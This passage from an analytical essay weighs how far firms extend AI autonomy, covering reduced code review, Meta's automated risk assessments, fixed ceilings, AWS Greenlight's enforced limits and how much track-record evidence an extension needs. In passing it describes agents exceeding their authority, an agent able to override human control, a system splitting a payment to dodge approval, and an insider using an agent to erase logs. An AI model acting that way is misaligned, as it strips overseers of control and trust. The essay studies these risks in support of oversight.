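For selection to work this way, firms' practices must differ, the differences must persist when practices are copied, and firms with less supervision must actually do better. The last condition is the doubtful one, because if careless firms bear the full consequences of their errors, the same process favours careful firms. Selection therefore pushes towards more autonomy mainly where errors are rare, are slow to appear or harm somebody else.

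Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state in small steps, each in line with existing incentives, without hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that dependence weakens each time an AI system takes over another role. For people to lose influence in this way, AI systems must be able to fill most of those roles, incentives must keep favouring this replacement, and people must fail to coordinate against those incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has less force against the narrower claim about review, because a firm can stop checking a system even if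 the system never improves.

### A company that ordered a doubling of output

The most detailed measurements of review under pressure come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's monthly merged pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

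The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
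|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the order, well before output doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Letting developers merge a change that only another AI system has reviewed is a large extension of AI autonomy.

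This is what the cost view predicts. He and colleagues attribute the shift to a volume of work that outgrew the reviewers, and they report no finding that the code had become safe to merge unread. Reviewers had less attention to give to all code, and they did not single out AI-written code as trustworthy. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

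It is less clear that the company lost anything. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were not noticeably more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would rarely have caught anything, in which case the company was right to save the time, whatever its reasons. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The review figures are also company-wide trends from a single enthusiastic adopter, and they cannot separate the effect of the target from everything else that changed in those months.

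Evidence from a wider sample is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among the contributors with the heaviest signs of automation, called "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. Review has therefore not declined everywhere as code has become easier to produce, but it has declined most where individuals produce far more than their colleagues can read.

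In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the number and size of AI-assisted changes, and pressure to be productive, led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not find it easier to keep up. The software company StrongDM goes further and forbids people to review its code.

### Meta's product risk reviews

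Meta's plan to automate its product reviews raises the question of who bears the loss when a review misses a risk. For years, people at the company had to assess each new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and approve it before launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for launch. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

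Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others as one reason for the plan. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told them that the company evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A former executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny would make Meta less likely to prevent harm to the outside world. In the formula's terms, the product team bears the delay of a review, while much of the loss from a harmful feature falls on users.

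Meta disputes this account. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents show Meta considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, the privacy profession's association, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules do not cover goes to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

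Both accounts can be largely true. People may write every rule, and a feature may still go out to billions of users without anyone having reviewed it. The system has then gained autonomy, even if its designers still control the policy. Under the formula, Meta should also start with low-risk decisions, as long as it counts its users' losses when deciding what is low-risk.

Later events fit the original report fairly well. In October 2025, The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) described job cuts in Meta's risk organisation. It also reported that AI reviews low-risk updates, which people audit afterwards, while people still review high or novel risks. This replaces prior human approval of low-risk updates with a later check. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) describes a programme "with AI at its core" that finds risks earlier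 and applies safeguards more consistently. Software may well be more consistent than hundreds of busy reviewers, but this is Meta's own assessment, and the people best placed to notice a missed risk may be outside the company.

### A competitor's account of the pressure

Executives rarely say in public that competition makes them less careful, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of AI, and calls for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay is about how fast developers build AI, not how much autonomy customers grant it, but in both cases a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay and gets only part of the benefit.

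Amodei's three-step plan reflects this. Anthropic commits on its own to the first step, which gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step would limit the rate of unchecked progress and requires companies in democratic countries to act together, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third requires agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, although all would do better if none did.

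Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should police itself. A company in the lead has more to gain than most from an agreement that slows everyone down. This is a good reason to be wary of such an agreement, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's account of commercial incentives, because that account is awkward for a company about to seek investors.

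In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes an opposing force. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is also a kind of selection, by job candidates instead of customers. The evidence is one executive's recollection, and the effect depends on outsiders being able to see the practice. Candidates may hear that a developer publishes its risk assessments, but they are unlikely to know what share of its code a person has read.

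### What holds autonomy back

The best-known argument against this alarm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must redesign their work, retrain people and settle who is responsible before they can use it for anything important. They argue that the delay is longest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in tests by its maker, the health-records company Epic, but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust new tools.

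Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that races to the bottom occur. They list several from American history, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and fire safety in clothing factories. In their view, these races happened because companies could pass the cost of poor safety on to others, and ended when regulation made the companies bear it. Inspections, liability and product labels have all worked. They add that the market sometimes punishes carelessness unaided, and cite driverless cars, where some of the more aggressive companies fell behind. (They leave military AI out of the analysis.)

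This is a strong answer to the claim that competition must always expand autonomy. In the formula, liability raises the firm's own L. If the invoice firm had to compensate underpaid suppliers in full, its break-even error rate would fall from 5 per cent back to 1.7 per cent. Meta's plan is a real example. An internal announcement said decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters, and Allyn and Bond note that the EU has stricter rules for online platforms.

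The answer is less reassuring about timing. The races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe often lasted for decades and killed many people before regulation caught up. Organisations can also change faster than they suggest. The company that He and colleagues studied moved most of its changes to automated review in less than a year, which was less time than it took to double its output. However, adoption raised output much less in old code than in new, which supports the idea that established systems resist change.

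Cost can restrain autonomy even when the law does not. If an error on one of the invoice firm's largest payments costs $30,000, a $3 review is worthwhile if the system gets at least one in 6,000 of them wrong. A finance director who cares only about money would therefore keep a person reviewing large payments long after letting the system handle small ones alone. A good enough record could remove this limit, although it can look permanent.

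Competition itself can delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it distorts the timing of deployment in two opposite ways. If being first brings an advantage, firms deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment instead of running their own. In accounts payable, being first brings little advantage, so it is often sensible to wait and learn from another organisation's failures.

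### Reliability and cost in the same formula

A firm that takes either cost or track records seriously needs both, although they are often treated as rival explanations. *The Digital Apprentice* bases its promotion rule on the clerk's correction rate, which is p × d. Dividing the formula by L shows that approval pays for itself while this rate is above c ÷ L. With a $3 review and a $300 loss, that limit is 1 per cent, the same one the invoice firm chose for promotion. If delay raised the cost of a review to $5, the limit would be 1.7 per cent. If the review still cost $3 but the firm bore only a third of each loss, it would be 3 per cent. Two firms with the same evidence could therefore set different limits because their review costs or losses differ.

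Costs also determine whether a firm gathers evidence at all. Suppose the invoice firm has just bought its system and thinks it equally likely that the error rate is 0.5 per cent or 4 per cent. The table shows how much the firm itself would gain or lose each month by ending prior approval.

| | Error rate is 0.5% | Error rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bears the full $300 per error | gains $21,000 | loses $42,000 |
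| Firm bears $100, outsiders bear $200 | gains $27,000 | gains $6,000 |

In the first row, the firm needs to know which error rate is correct. Without evidence, it should keep the clerk, because ending approval would lose the firm an average of $10,500 a month. A trial that settled the question would let the firm end approval only if the error rate was low. Being able to do so is worth an average of $10,500 a month, so a few weeks in shadow mode would be a good investment.

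In the second row, the firm gains by ending approval either way. The trial is worth nothing to it because no result would change its decision. If the error rate is 4 per cent, the suppliers lose an extra $48,000 a month. A promotion rule would help them, but the firm has no financial reason to adopt one unless a law, a contract or an angry supplier makes it pay for the errors.

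## The view that fixed limits should decide, not track records

A firm has little reason to collect evidence about errors that harm only others, and it may misjudge the evidence it does collect. Supporters of fixed limits therefore want some decisions not to depend on the firm's judgement at all. Some argue from principle that no AI system should ever be fully autonomous. Others would grant autonomy only where the harm would be tolerable even if the system behaved as badly as its permissions allow.

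### Ceilings on principle

The best-known argument for a universal ceiling is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They rank systems by how far the model controls what a program does. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. Higher up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then decides which tools to use and how, then decides whether to continue for another step. At the top, it writes and runs its own code, beyond any constraints that people set in advance. They consider the benefits and risks at each level for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people increase as people give up more control.

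A ceiling on autonomy needs a stronger reason than a steady rise in risk, since the benefits may rise too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the highest level of autonomy adds a different risk, because an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. This is a serious problem for earned autonomy, which relies on the organisation withdrawing autonomy when results are poor. If an agent can disable the means of withdrawal, the organisation may be unable to act on the first bad result, however good the earlier ones were.

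They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Even a long record of correct readings would not have made it safe to let those computers order a response on their own.

It is harder to say where the limit lies. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, sometimes with a person approving every command. By the definition used here, an agent supervised this closely has little autonomy, so writing code is a poor test of whether people are in control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sets the limit at systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The invoice system crosses neither limit, even when it pays 9,700 invoices a month that nobody checks. Limits this high may protect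 society from losing control of AI, but they give a finance director almost no guidance.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets limits that are closer to everyday work. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This fits the earlier position of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that he wants advanced systems to be subordinate and controllable.

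Suppose a large invoice is due today and the only person who can approve it is on holiday. A system that puts finishing the task first might split the payment into smaller amounts that it can pay without approval. Under Microsoft's draft, the system should leave the invoice unpaid. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. It is unknown how reliably a model trained on the draft would obey it.

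### Limits based on possible harm

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced on 1 May. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive, low-value process needs to exist before automating it.

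The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Under this rule, the invoice firm could not let the system alone judge which invoices are doubtful enough to send to a clerk.

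The agencies are cautious because they consider existing tests of agent security too immature to rely on. Results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect live conditions. Until methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Unlike the limit that Mitchell and colleagues propose, this one is provisional and could be raised as security practices and standards improve, though not on the basis of an agent's own good record.

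One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invoice firm's case. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing without delays. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The agent's past accuracy is irrelevant here. The organisation could have predicted the possible damage from the permissions when it granted them.

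The guidance is less strict than its main advice, which is to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. They leave organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Because likelihood is included, a firm could argue that an action is low-risk because its system has never got it wrong. A firm that wants a fixed limit would need to set it by impact and reversibility alone.

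### Instructions and enforced limits

A fixed limit works only if the system cannot exceed it. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University reported that AI agents exceeded the authority granted to them in 19.2 per cent of runs. If a firm's own agent did so at the same rate and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one breach in ten runs would be 88 per cent.

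An agent can exceed its authority only if its permissions allow more than it is authorised to do, so limits on an account are more dependable than instructions in a prompt.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the difference with an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. An instruction to leave logs alone might have stopped it, but the agent would have had to weigh that instruction against the insider's request. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change logs, it could not have done so, however the request was worded.

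Limits also have to be enforced continuously. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts, and the agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a permission that was valid then but should have expired since.

Microsoft's draft is more like an instruction than an enforced limit, because it depends on how the model behaves. Software can enforce only conditions that somebody has thought of and written precisely, so a model that stops when it meets an obstacle would help in situations those conditions don't cover. But an organisation cannot treat the draft as a fixed limit without knowing how often the model fails to stop.

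### AWS Greenlight and formal proof

In December 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, released a preview of Greenlight, a service for enforcing limits on agents. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at the launch that even a very low error rate is not enough for long tasks. As Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, he said that a 0.1 per cent error rate over 1,000 loops gives a success rate of about 35 per cent. The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. To complete nine in ten such tasks, the agent could make an error only about once in 9,500 loops.

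*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that starts by denying an agent access to every tool and network destination. A team then chooses what to allow. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and logs. Software checks the rules by automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. The software flags rules that conflict and any route to something the agent should not reach. Before accepting a new rule, the team can see which past actions it would have blocked. Once the team approves the rules, a gateway outside the agent checks each request to use a tool and blocks any that break the rules. The agent can't change the rules or go around the gateway.

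A simple version for the invoice firm shows why a proof can be stronger than a test. Suppose the system's 9,700 payments average $400, so it normally pays about $185,000 each working day. The gateway allows a payment of *a* dollars only if

a ≤ 20,000 and D + a ≤ 200,000

where D is the total the system has already paid that day. At the start of the day, D is 0. Whenever the system requests a payment, the gateway either refuses it, leaving D unchanged, or allows it, in which case the new total is D + a, which cannot exceed 200,000. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests, in any order.

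This argument would hold for any language model, whether better, worse or under a fraudster's control. But a track record is evidence about a particular system in the conditions it has operated in so far.

Greenlight is meant to handle harder problems, including permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together, as Millward (2026) notes in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. Suppose the invoice system may update a supplier's bank details and may pay any supplier whose details are on file. Together, these permissions let the system send money to any account. A check of every possible sequence of actions would find this route. The firm could then require a person to confirm new bank details before the next payment.

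In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, the analyst Frank Dickson regards this search through sequences as one of Greenlight's real advances over earlier products. He points out that AWS and Microsoft already offered tools for enforcing rules outside the agent. He also says the proofs have limits because they assume that tools report their actions accurately, a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another, and some questions produce no answer. According to AWS's documentation, checking one gateway does not rule out the agent reaching another.

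The table applies these points to the invoice firm.

| What the firm wants to be sure of | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $20,000 | The gateway will refuse any larger request | Whether the payment tool sends the amount requested, and whether the system can pay by another route |
| No invoice above $20,000 is paid in parts | The gateway will refuse payments that take an invoice's total above the limit | Whether one debt appears under two invoice numbers |
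| Money goes only to known suppliers | Every payment goes to an account on file | Whether the account on file belongs to the supplier |
| The goods arrived | A delivery record exists | Whether the record is true |
| The payment is right | Nothing beyond the rules above | Whether the firm owes this amount to this supplier |

The last row matters most for everyday accuracy. A 1 per cent error rate results in 97 wrong payments a month, all of which could comply with every rule. Underpaying a small supplier, for example, breaks no spending limit. A proof also does not improve Garman's 37 per cent success rate, though it can prevent certain kinds of disaster among the failures.

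Someone also has to choose the right rules. Dickson observes that much of a company's policy is in the heads of experienced staff or in unrecorded exceptions, and that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is correct. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, gives the example of telling an agent to use good judgement with upset customers. A company can enforce a cap on refunds, but it would need a person to interpret "good judgement". Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers would need their help to put the new tools in place. The early users that Pogorelec names, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, have announced plans for Greenlight but no results.

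Even a correct proof may allow a large loss. The invoice firm cannot set its daily cap below its normal spending without stopping legitimate payments, so it can guarantee only that it will lose no more than $200,000 in a day. Restricting where the money can go may help more than restricting the amount, because an overpaid supplier can usually return the money or credit it against the next invoice, and a fraudster won't.

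### The cost of a ceiling

Critics reply that fixed limits mean losing real benefits. Many businesses require a person to review an agent's critical decisions, and *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, because agents are constantly waiting for people.

The cost of a fixed limit depends on how much work it covers. Suppose the invoice system's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, but a permanent rule still requires a clerk to approve all 10,000 invoices. With the same review costs and losses per error as before, the firm spends $30,000 a month to prevent $1,800 in losses, which would be hard to justify. But if only the 100 invoices above $20,000 need approval, and an error on one of them costs $30,000, the firm spends $300 a month to prevent the same $1,800 in losses on average.

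A narrow ceiling also helps where evidence builds up too slowly. To justify letting the system pay large invoices without approval, its error rate would have to be below the earlier break-even point of one in 6,000. At 100 large invoices a month, the system would take five years just to make 6,000 such payments, and by then the firm would probably have replaced the model several times. The record on small invoices is much longer, but it may not apply to large ones, which fraudsters have more reason to target.

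*Prove It, Part 2* (2026), by Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues at AWS, promotes automated reasoning as a way to control agents' actions with full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual checks. AWS sells this technology, but software can plausibly enforce a spending limit for less than it costs to have a clerk approve each payment. The comparison leaves out other problems a good clerk might catch, such as a bill for goods the firm never ordered.

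Ceilings may also fail because people get around them. An employee who needs an urgent payment could split an invoice, lend the system a login with wider permissions or ask an administrator to approve a whole category of action permanently. In the purchasing scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organisation grants excessive access to reduce friction. The scenario is invented, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

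The risk of bypassing is a stronger reason to design limits carefully than to abandon them. The invoice firm could test a proposed rule on last month's payments to see how much legitimate work it would have blocked. After introducing the rule, it could check for a cluster of payments just under $20,000. It could also give staff a quick, recorded way to request an exception from a named person, so that they have less reason to work around the rule.

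### Earned autonomy below a ceiling

An organisation can combine fixed limits with earned autonomy if the limits define which actions a system may ever take alone, and its track record determines how much of that range it has now. Shajari's design for agents that request more authority works this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also combine the two. They give strict advice on high-impact actions, but recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them.

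For the invoice firm, the combination might look like this.

| Action | Fixed limit | What a good record can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $20,000 to an account on file | The gateway enforces the payment limit and the daily cap | The firm can move from approving every payment to checking a sample |
| Pay more than $20,000 | A person approves every payment | Nothing |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The system may propose a change, but a person confirms it with the supplier | Nothing |
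| Delete or edit payment logs | The system has no access | Nothing |

The ceilings make experiments in the first row safer. If the firm promotes the system too early, the mistakes will cost money, but they cannot include a $500,000 payment to a stranger. The ceilings cannot ensure that ordinary payments are right, so the promotion rule covers those. Someone must also stay able to judge large invoices, since reviewers can lose skill when a system does most of the work.

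The firm also needs a separate procedure for raising a ceiling. A good reason to raise one might be a new arrangement with the bank that lets the firm recall payments within a day, because this reduces the harm an error can do. Twelve months without an error would not be enough. The decision should belong to someone who is not responsible for processing invoices quickly, or the pressure to cut costs will return.

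Greenlight's updates could blur this distinction. After deployment, the service can use records of an agent's recent activity to propose rule changes, which people review and approve. CBINEWS reports that AWS expects agents to need fewer referrals to people as the rules improve. That may suit rules about routine payments. But if the same process can propose raising the $20,000 limit, and a busy manager accepts most proposals, the limit will rise because of the agent's track record. To prevent this, the firm would have to exclude its fixed limits from these updates.

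## How much evidence an extension needs

Up to a ceiling, how much a system may do alone depends on its track record, and a firm can calculate how long that record must be. A few hundred cases are often enough when the errors are common and minor, but if they are rare and disastrous, the firm can need more cases than it will ever handle.

### The rule of three

Suppose a reviewer checks n of the invoice system's payments and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that gets one payment in 500 wrong will usually get 100 right in a row. But the firm can work out how high the error rate could be before such a clean record became implausible.

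If the true error rate is p and the payments are independent, the chance that one payment is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians call a record implausible if its chance is below 5 per cent. The highest plausible error rate therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

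p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. That bound is 1.2 per cent after 250 clean cases, a number that also appears in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. A firm that wants 99 per cent confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The invoice firm's reviews cost more than they save when the system's error rate is below about 1.7 per cent. To show that the rate is below that level, the firm needs about 180 cases without an error, which is less than half a day's invoices.

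Each error that the reviewer finds raises the bound.

| Errors found | Upper bound is about | After 250 cases | After 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 15.7/n | 6.3% | 1.6% |

The last row is relevant to the promotion rule the firm applied earlier. The clerk corrected 9 payments in a window of 1,000, and the system passed because its 0.9 per cent correction rate was below the 1 per cent limit. But the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.6 per cent. To be confident that it was below 1 per cent, the firm should have allowed no more than 4 corrections in the window. If the true rate is 0.9 per cent, the firm would need a window of about 24,000 payments to have even a 50 per cent chance of showing that it is below 1 per cent.

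Requiring a trial with no errors can reject good systems, because they make mistakes too. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent is well below the 1.7 per cent limit, but has only a 41 per cent chance of getting 180 payments in a row right. A longer trial that allows a few errors gives the same protection against bad systems and rejects fewer good ones.

| Payments checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
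|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 41% |
| 285 | 1 | 58% |
| 465 | 3 | 79% |
| 630 | 5 | 90% |

The longest of these trials takes less than two days at 10,000 invoices a month, but would take a year for a process with 50 cases a month.

### Which cases count

n should include only cases whose outcome somebody checked. If the system pays 9,700 invoices alone and a person reviews a random 500 of them and finds no errors that month, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. Using all 9,700 would give 0.03 per cent, but nobody checked the other 9,200 payments.

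A check is also weaker evidence if the checker misses errors. If a clerk catches 60 per cent of them, the firm must divide the bound by 0.6, so it would need 300 clean cases instead of 180. It would need 600 if the clerk were tired and caught only 30 per cent.

The firm must also fix the size of the trial in advance. A system with an error rate of 1.7 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of getting 180 payments in a row right. If the firm splits a month's invoices into 55 runs of 180 and promotes the system after the first clean run, the system has a 94 per cent chance of being promoted.

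The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 invoices come from 50 suppliers, and the system tends to get either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong, because its mistakes come from misreading that supplier's layout or discount terms. In effect, the firm has tested only 50 cases. If it finds no errors, it can conclude only that the system mishandles fewer than about 6 per cent of suppliers like these, a limit 20 times higher than the 0.3 per cent the rule seemed to give. Running the same invoices through the system again adds even less evidence.

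### Errors too rare to count

Suppose the firm worries about a payment large enough to ruin it, and wants to show that the system makes such an error less than once in 100,000 invoices. By the rule of three, it needs 300,000 invoices without such an error. A clerk checking every invoice would take 30 months to reach that number, at a cost of $900,000. If the firm checked only 500 invoices a month, the trial would take 50 years. Even at an error rate of one in 100,000, the system would make a ruinous payment about once every ten months on average.

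The same problem affects large invoices, though less severely. Their break-even rate is one error in 6,000, so the firm needs 18,000 large invoices without an error to show that the system is below that rate. Collecting that many would take 15 years.

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that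 developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone.

One reply is to count more common events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that crashes are far more frequent than deaths and that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. About a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This works if minor and severe failures have the same causes, so that a system with fewer minor failures also has fewer severe ones. Invoice processing fits this condition poorly. A system that almost never misreads a total may still pay a forged invoice, because the forger designed it to look routine.

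Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software in aircraft and nuclear plants, where requirements can be as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. More generally, after n clean cases the chance that the next m will also be clean is about

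n / (n + m)

After a program has processed 10,000 invoices without error, it has an even chance of processing another 10,000 without error but only a 10 per cent chance of processing another 90,000. An observer with good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior reason rather than from the program's record. If a program must typically run for a million hours between failures and the testers have only a thousand hours, they essentially have to believe it is reliable before they begin.

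Fixing errors as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault they found. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70, because the frequent faults had gone and the remaining ones took longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not. The same applies to an AI system each time its vendor updates the model.

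### What other evidence can supply

If experience cannot rule out a rare disaster, the firm needs another kind of evidence, and might start with the vendor's history. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects, the chance that the next one fails is still one in twelve. A good history is a reason to choose one vendor over another, but it falls far short of showing that the chance of failure is as low as one in 100,000.

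Analysing the design can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a forged invoice leads to a ruinous payment only if the system accepts it and the person who telephones the supplier to confirm the new bank details is also fooled. If the system accepts at most one forgery in 1,000 and the telephone check misses at most one in 100, a forger succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts. The firm can test each safeguard separately with planted forgeries, using 3,000 trials without a failure for the first and 300 for the second.

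The saving depends on the two safeguards failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A forgery that gets past the system may also fool the employee, particularly if the forger has supplied the telephone number. If the employee misses half of the forgeries that get past the system, a forger succeeds once in 2,000 attempts.

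A proof can rule out some failures entirely, within the limits described for AWS Greenlight. But Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs contain mistakes, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

The 2011 article also considers whether faster computers solve the problem, since engineers can now simulate huge amounts of testing. The invoice firm could run 300,000 old invoices through a new model in an afternoon, but it would have to trust the recorded answers. If clerks settled one old invoice in 1,000 wrongly, about 300 of those answers would be wrong, while a system that errs once in 100,000 cases would make only about 3 errors.

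Containment avoids the need to estimate a rare error rate. The gateway's $200,000 daily cap holds whether the system fails once in a thousand invoices or once in a million. The firm must then decide whether it could survive the largest loss the cap allows, which it can judge much better from its accounts than from a trial. This is the strongest statistical argument for ceilings like this one, because they are most useful against rare errors, which a track record reveals least about.

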